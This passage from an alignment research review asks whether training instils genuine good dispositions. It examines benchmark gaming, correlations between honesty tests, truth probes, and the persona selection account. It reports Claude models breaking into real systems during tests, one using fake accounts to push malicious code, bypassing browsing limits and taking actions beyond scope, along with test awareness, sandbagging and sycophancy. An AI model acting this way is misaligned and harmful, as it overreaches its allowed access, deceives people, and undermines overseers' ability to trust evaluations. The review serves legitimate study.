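These findings could explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues followed their documents with training examples that agreed with the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used general chat from Anthropic's training, which presumably showed an assistant behaving much as the constitution describes. OpenAI's model had neither, and its RL rewarded success at mathematics and code. Researchers could test this explanation by using Anthropic's documents in OpenAI's training pipeline, with and without a small amount of safety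 training at the end.

### Good scores and reckless agents

Even large gains on misconduct tests might not reflect a good disposition. The near-test scenarios showed that a model can improve on a test without improving more broadly. Cotra (2026) likewise argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, across the industry, it is hard to tell whether companies' training has improved their models or only taught them to game alignment benchmarks.

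When Anthropic published the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* in May 2026, it had already used them on every model it had released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The behaviour of these models is therefore relevant, but it can't show how much difference the methods made, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without them.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously rated it "very low". The *Risk Report* treats severe misalignment that appears everywhere separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that the second kind may be harder to find than Anthropic expects. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

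The independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

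Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's own evidence did not convince these informed outsiders that Claude's dispositions are good, though the review does not show that the dispositions are bad.

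Meanwhile, some of the models had behaved badly outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a criticism that the company had also told Congress that the configuration error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, a statement it later withdrew.

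Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A model can apparently be open about its actions and still act recklessly, so training for honesty would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so the search does not imply a failure rate of four in 481 million.

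A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a more useful rate for one situation. The Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This was plainly deceptive, whatever the model reported to the people who set the task.

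Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from other evaluations and internal work in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. But a model that understood and cared about the purpose of a restriction would normally stop or ask.

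The models may not have seen an ethical question, which could explain why training in ethical reasoning did not prevent these actions. The blackmail test involves an affair, a threat and a victim, so the wrong option is obvious. But a model trying to retrieve a file may treat a barrier as a technical problem, especially if it believes that the network is simulated. Training it to reason well about dilemmas would then help only if it recognised that it faced one. Rewards for completing tasks may also counteract the ethical training.

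The Institute found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training should also make reckless actions rarer in ordinary use, but models that had only become more aware of tests would be as reckless as before whenever they thought nobody was evaluating them.

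## Whether one trait or one internal signal lies behind the results

Openness and caution did not go together in Claude's break-ins, but anyone who hopes to train good dispositions in general has to assume that such properties have a common source. Researchers have looked for one in test scores, models' activations and the characters that models learn to imitate.

### Correlations between tests

If a single trait produced many kinds of good behaviour, models that did well on one test would tend to do well on others. As background to their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether this was true of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests of deception, cheating, abstention, sycophancy, health advice and other matters. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and about 0 if the two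 rankings are unrelated.

The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the link is weak, since two tests with a correlation of 0.107 share only about 1% of their variance. The correlations also varied widely between pairs. AbstentionBench correlated well with an internal test of how models handle missing information, and two tests of sycophancy correlated with each other. Two tests of reward hacking did not, although researchers had designed both to measure the same thing.

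Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3–20.8% in shuffled data. The shuffled-data percentages are high because 13 models can differ in at most 12 independent ways, and the first component is always the largest.

If one trait raised every score equally, the first component would be close to a plain average of the tests. But a plain average captures only about (1 + 32 × 0.107)/33, or 13%, of the variance, so the first component must weight some tests much more heavily than others, and perhaps some negatively. It is associated with tests of deception, factuality, harmful sycophancy, false claims of real-world experience and professional health advice. That looks more like a cluster around truthfulness and care than a general factor of good behaviour.

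The component had some predictive value. When the researchers calculated it from all but one test and used it to rank the models on the remaining test, the average correlation was 0.288. It fell to 0.165 after they removed the part of each score predictable from the models' ability in science, mathematics and coding. The same adjustment reduced the average correlation between tests to 0.063, so ability explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

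None of these figures identifies a cause. OpenAI trained all 13 models, and many are closely related. If it improved its data on factuality and sycophancy for the same release, both scores would rise together without any shared trait. Nor would low correlations rule out a trait. If the 13 models were about equally honest, most of the differences between their scores would be noise, even if honesty were a single trait within each model. To learn whether improving one property improves another, a developer has to change one and measure the other. Among Paleka and colleagues' forecasters, coherence and accuracy were correlated across models, but correcting one did not reliably improve the other.

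The results for individual traits also fit poorly with the idea of a distinct honesty trait. Of the seven beneficial traits the researchers measured, planning for possible harms predicted results on DeceptionBench best (a correlation of 0.91), ahead of truthfulness. Picking the highest of seven correlations exaggerates its size when there are only 13 models, but one would still expect truthfulness to be the best predictor if honesty were a distinct trait.

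### The same question about children

Psychologists have also argued about whether honesty is a single trait in people. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in sports and at parties. The correlation between tests averaged only about 0.23, and was higher when the situations were alike. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

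Later re-analyses found more consistency in the same data. In 1963 Roger Burton reported a general component that accounted for between a third and a half of the variance in the most reliable tests. Other psychologists pointed out that a single test is a noisy measure and that combining tests reduces the noise. If two tests have an average correlation of r, a total over k tests should correlate with a total over k similar tests at about

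kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If nine tests of honesty have an average correlation of r = 0.23 with each other, their combined score has a reliability of 0.73. A child's overall record of honesty is therefore fairly stable, even though behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts behaviour in another.

The same formula gives about 0.80 for OpenAI's 33 tests, or 0.69 after the adjustment for ability. An average over many alignment tests could therefore rank models quite reliably, but it would still poorly predict whether a particular model will falsify a particular log, which is usually what a developer needs to know. The comparison is loose because Hartshorne and May's tests all concerned deceit, while OpenAI's covered much more and so should be expected to correlate less with one another.

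### Directions for truth inside a model

Test scores compare different models, but researchers can use a probe to look for a common source within one model. They test whether the activations that mark one kind of statement as true also mark other kinds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were linear, so each one multiplies the numbers in the activations by weights and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

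The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. They added two kinds of lying:

- In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question neutrally. A user with a relevant doctorate then proposed an answer, and the response counted as a lie if the model switched to it.
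- In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person. A false statement then met the user's expectation, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on, with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, such as concealed insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, barely better than guessing.

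The expectation-inverted result depends partly on how the statements were labelled. Whether a true statement from someone pretending to be dishonest counts as a lie depends on the definition of "lie". A probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds, so it mostly got them backwards. It had apparently learned to detect literal truth with the labels reversed, so the model still represented which statements were true.

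The sycophancy result matters more for training honesty. It could help explain why training against one kind of pressure often leaves a model vulnerable to another. But the model may have sincerely revised some of its answers because an apparent expert told it something different. If so, those answers were not lies, and a truth probe had no lie to detect in them.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain had failed to find it. But a probe can do well on every domain without there being a common signal. Suppose one number in the activations indicates truth in factual statements, and a second, unrelated number indicates honesty towards a user with an opinion. A probe that reads only the first number would fail on sycophancy, but one that adds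 the two would work on both, even though they share no signal. The researchers themselves suggest that their general directions may be sums of this kind.

Their next experiment also counts against a single signal, and shows that different kinds of truth overlap unevenly. They removed the general direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each worked across domains. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they still found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. When they removed the information that identified one kind of truth, probes for other kinds stayed accurate on their own material but no longer worked in some of the other domains.

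The researchers could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two sets of weights and Σ describes how the activations vary in the test data. The result is less remarkable than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one probe was already nearly perfect there. A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect one will also do well.

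A model may not use a direction that researchers can read from its activations. To test whether it does, Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes alter the odds by only about 5–7%. The specific directions also had an advantage in this test because most of them came from factual material, while the general direction mixed in sycophancy. Still, a developer could not assume that strengthening a general truth direction would make a model more truthful.

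Assistant training appears to increase the separation. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions they scored 0.59 and 0.62, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Since training can apparently weaken the links between kinds of honesty, a developer cannot treat them as fixed. These results do not show that the separation causes sycophancy.

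### Signals of confidence and of lying

Calibration would transfer most easily if a model had one signal of how likely it was to be right, whatever the task. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, looked for such a signal by probing the activations of five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after they answered. The study used three datasets each for factual recall, logic and mathematics.

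Within a domain, the models' activations contained information that their stated confidence did not reflect. On factual questions, the best probe of the activations after an answer had an AUROC 0.10 higher than the model's stated confidence and a calibration error 0.17 lower. On logic the differences were 0.15 and 0.18. Kale then trained predictors to estimate the post-answer probe's output from the activations before the answer. They recovered 66% of the AUROC gap between pre-answer and post-answer probes on facts, 59% on logic and 32% on mathematics. They also beat ordinary probes on new datasets within the same domain.

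They failed across domains. With 500 training examples, their average calibration error was 0.561, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary probe, and with 400 examples the ordinary probe had the lower error. Both figures are very poor. Kale had balanced the data so that every model was right on between 35% and 65% of questions, so a predictor that always gave 50% would have had an error of at most 0.15.

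Errors this large suggest that the probes became extremely confident when they met unfamiliar activations. That could happen even if some information about which answers were right had transferred, and Kale doesn't report the AUROC, which would measure this. In the training experiments, the ranking of answers transferred better than the level of confidence. Kale's result is therefore evidence against a confidence scale that already exists in the model and works on every task, but weaker evidence against any shared signal. The partial transfer from mathematics to factual questions also suggests that training can build connections that a probe on an unchanged model would not find.

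Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors also transferred poorly to new kinds of lie. More variety in the training data made no difference, and most of the improvement on familiar kinds came within the first 400 examples. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught models that were deliberately underperforming.

Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it, whereas Hopkins and colleagues held some kinds of lie out of training. A direction that fits every known kind of lie may still miss a new kind. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

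Larger models did much better without fine-tuning. When prompted, Qwen3-235B distinguished its own lies from its truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. Across model sizes, however, prompts that asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied worked better than prompts that asked the model about itself. A model can answer the first kind of question by reading the transcript carefully, without access to whatever produced the lie. It could therefore be good at recognising lies without having an internal signal that training could connect to honest speech.

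Hopkins and colleagues also doubt that all their examples belong together. A model playing a company spokesperson may represent different things as true while in that role. A model that changes its mind under mild pressure may be following a cue without any aim to mislead. In one category, where models defended their own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable when checked. If some of these "lies" have nothing in common with the others inside the model, no detector could learn a feature that covers them all.

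### Training as the choice of a character

A general disposition might not need a general truth signal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to imitate a vast range of people and fictional characters, and that assistant training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

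One of their examples concerns honesty directly. A developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret and could train it to say either that it does not know what the prompt says or that it can't reveal it. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a 95% chance to the Assistant being candid and 5% to its being deceptive. A candid character would falsely claim ignorance 1% of the time and a deceptive one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the Assistant is deceptive after one such answer is

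(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%

Real training changes a model in small steps, and Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat training strictly as this kind of inference. But the calculation shows how training on an example about secrecy could affect a model's honesty in general.

This account makes different predictions from the idea that training connects an internal signal to what the model says:

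| Question | One shared signal | A selected character |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on one trait change traits unrelated to truth? | Only if they use the same signal | Yes, if the traits go together in people |
| Does the reason for a false answer matter? | Not much, if the model still represents it as false | Yes, because it changes what the answer implies about the speaker |
| Can a description change behaviour without examples? | There is no reason to expect it | Yes |
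| Does calibration training improve the ranking of answers? | Yes, wherever the signal is the same | Not by itself |

The first three rows mostly support the character account. Emergent misalignment affects much more than truthfulness, and a legitimate reason for the request mostly prevents it. Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

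In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning draws on characters the model had already learned. They reasonably warn that features for existing characters may be easier to find than features that assistant training creates from scratch, which would bias the evidence towards this interpretation.

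The last row is harder to explain by character. A modest model hedges more, but modesty doesn't help it identify which of its answers are wrong. Selecting a modest character could therefore lower a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, as calibration training often did. To get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, a model needs information about the answers themselves, and Kale's results suggest that this information differs between kinds of task. The two accounts may therefore explain different parts of calibration.

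The trait and the internal signal may depend on each other. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on falsehoods does the most damage when the model strongly disbelieves them. A model could hardly infer that the speaker is a liar unless it first represented the statement as false.

### How far a character trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how traits spread between topics. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic, then counted how often the same behaviour appeared on others. For example, they trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs.

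The rates inside and outside the training subject followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on about 31% of questions in the new subject. A model that did so on 84% of medical questions would do so on about 54% in the new subject. Each pair of subjects had its own line, but for a given pair, models from different families mostly fell on the same line. When the researchers left a model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

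A model trained to flatter people about legal questions flattered them nearly as often about money and sport. Together with Ying and colleagues' results, this suggests that sycophancy is a coherent trait across subjects but largely separate from other forms of dishonesty. Training a model to be honest under social pressure in law might therefore transfer well to finance without making the model more truthful about its own work.

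The results for unsafe advice fit the idea of a single character less well. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of a model, it could still learn to give unsafe medical advice, but the behaviour spread less to other topics. For home repairs, the slope β was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers. If the model were simply adopting an unsafe character, the choice of layers should matter less. Ordinary constraints on training, such as penalising large weights, reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour the model was trained on.

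However, Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the same trait from one subject to another, so their experiment does not test the character account's more distinctive claim, that different traits change together because they go together in people. OpenAI's weak correlations between tests are not clear evidence against this claim, because a good imitation of people could be just as inconsistent as Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren. A better test would be to train a model only to admit its mistakes, then check whether its other traits changed in proportion to how strongly each correlates with candour in people.

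Without such tests, the account can explain too much. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 answering "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then correcting itself. They suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but if both consistent and inconsistent behaviour are taken as evidence of a character, played well or badly, neither can count against the account.

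Marks and colleagues also report a result that does not fit the simplest version of the account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tends to choose and a harmful one it tends to avoid. In one example, it gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The model Anthropic trained it from usually gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's text, not only the Assistant's own. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

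Even a well-chosen character may not be stable. According to *The Assistant Axis*, assistant training moves models towards a particular region of the space of possible characters but ties them to it only loosely. Marks and colleagues recount that emotional conversations can move a model away from that region, after which it behaves less like an assistant. Restricting the model's activations to a fixed range along one direction made its behaviour more stable, including against prompts designed to bring out a different character. That restriction is applied while the model runs, so it does not show that training alone could make the character as stable.
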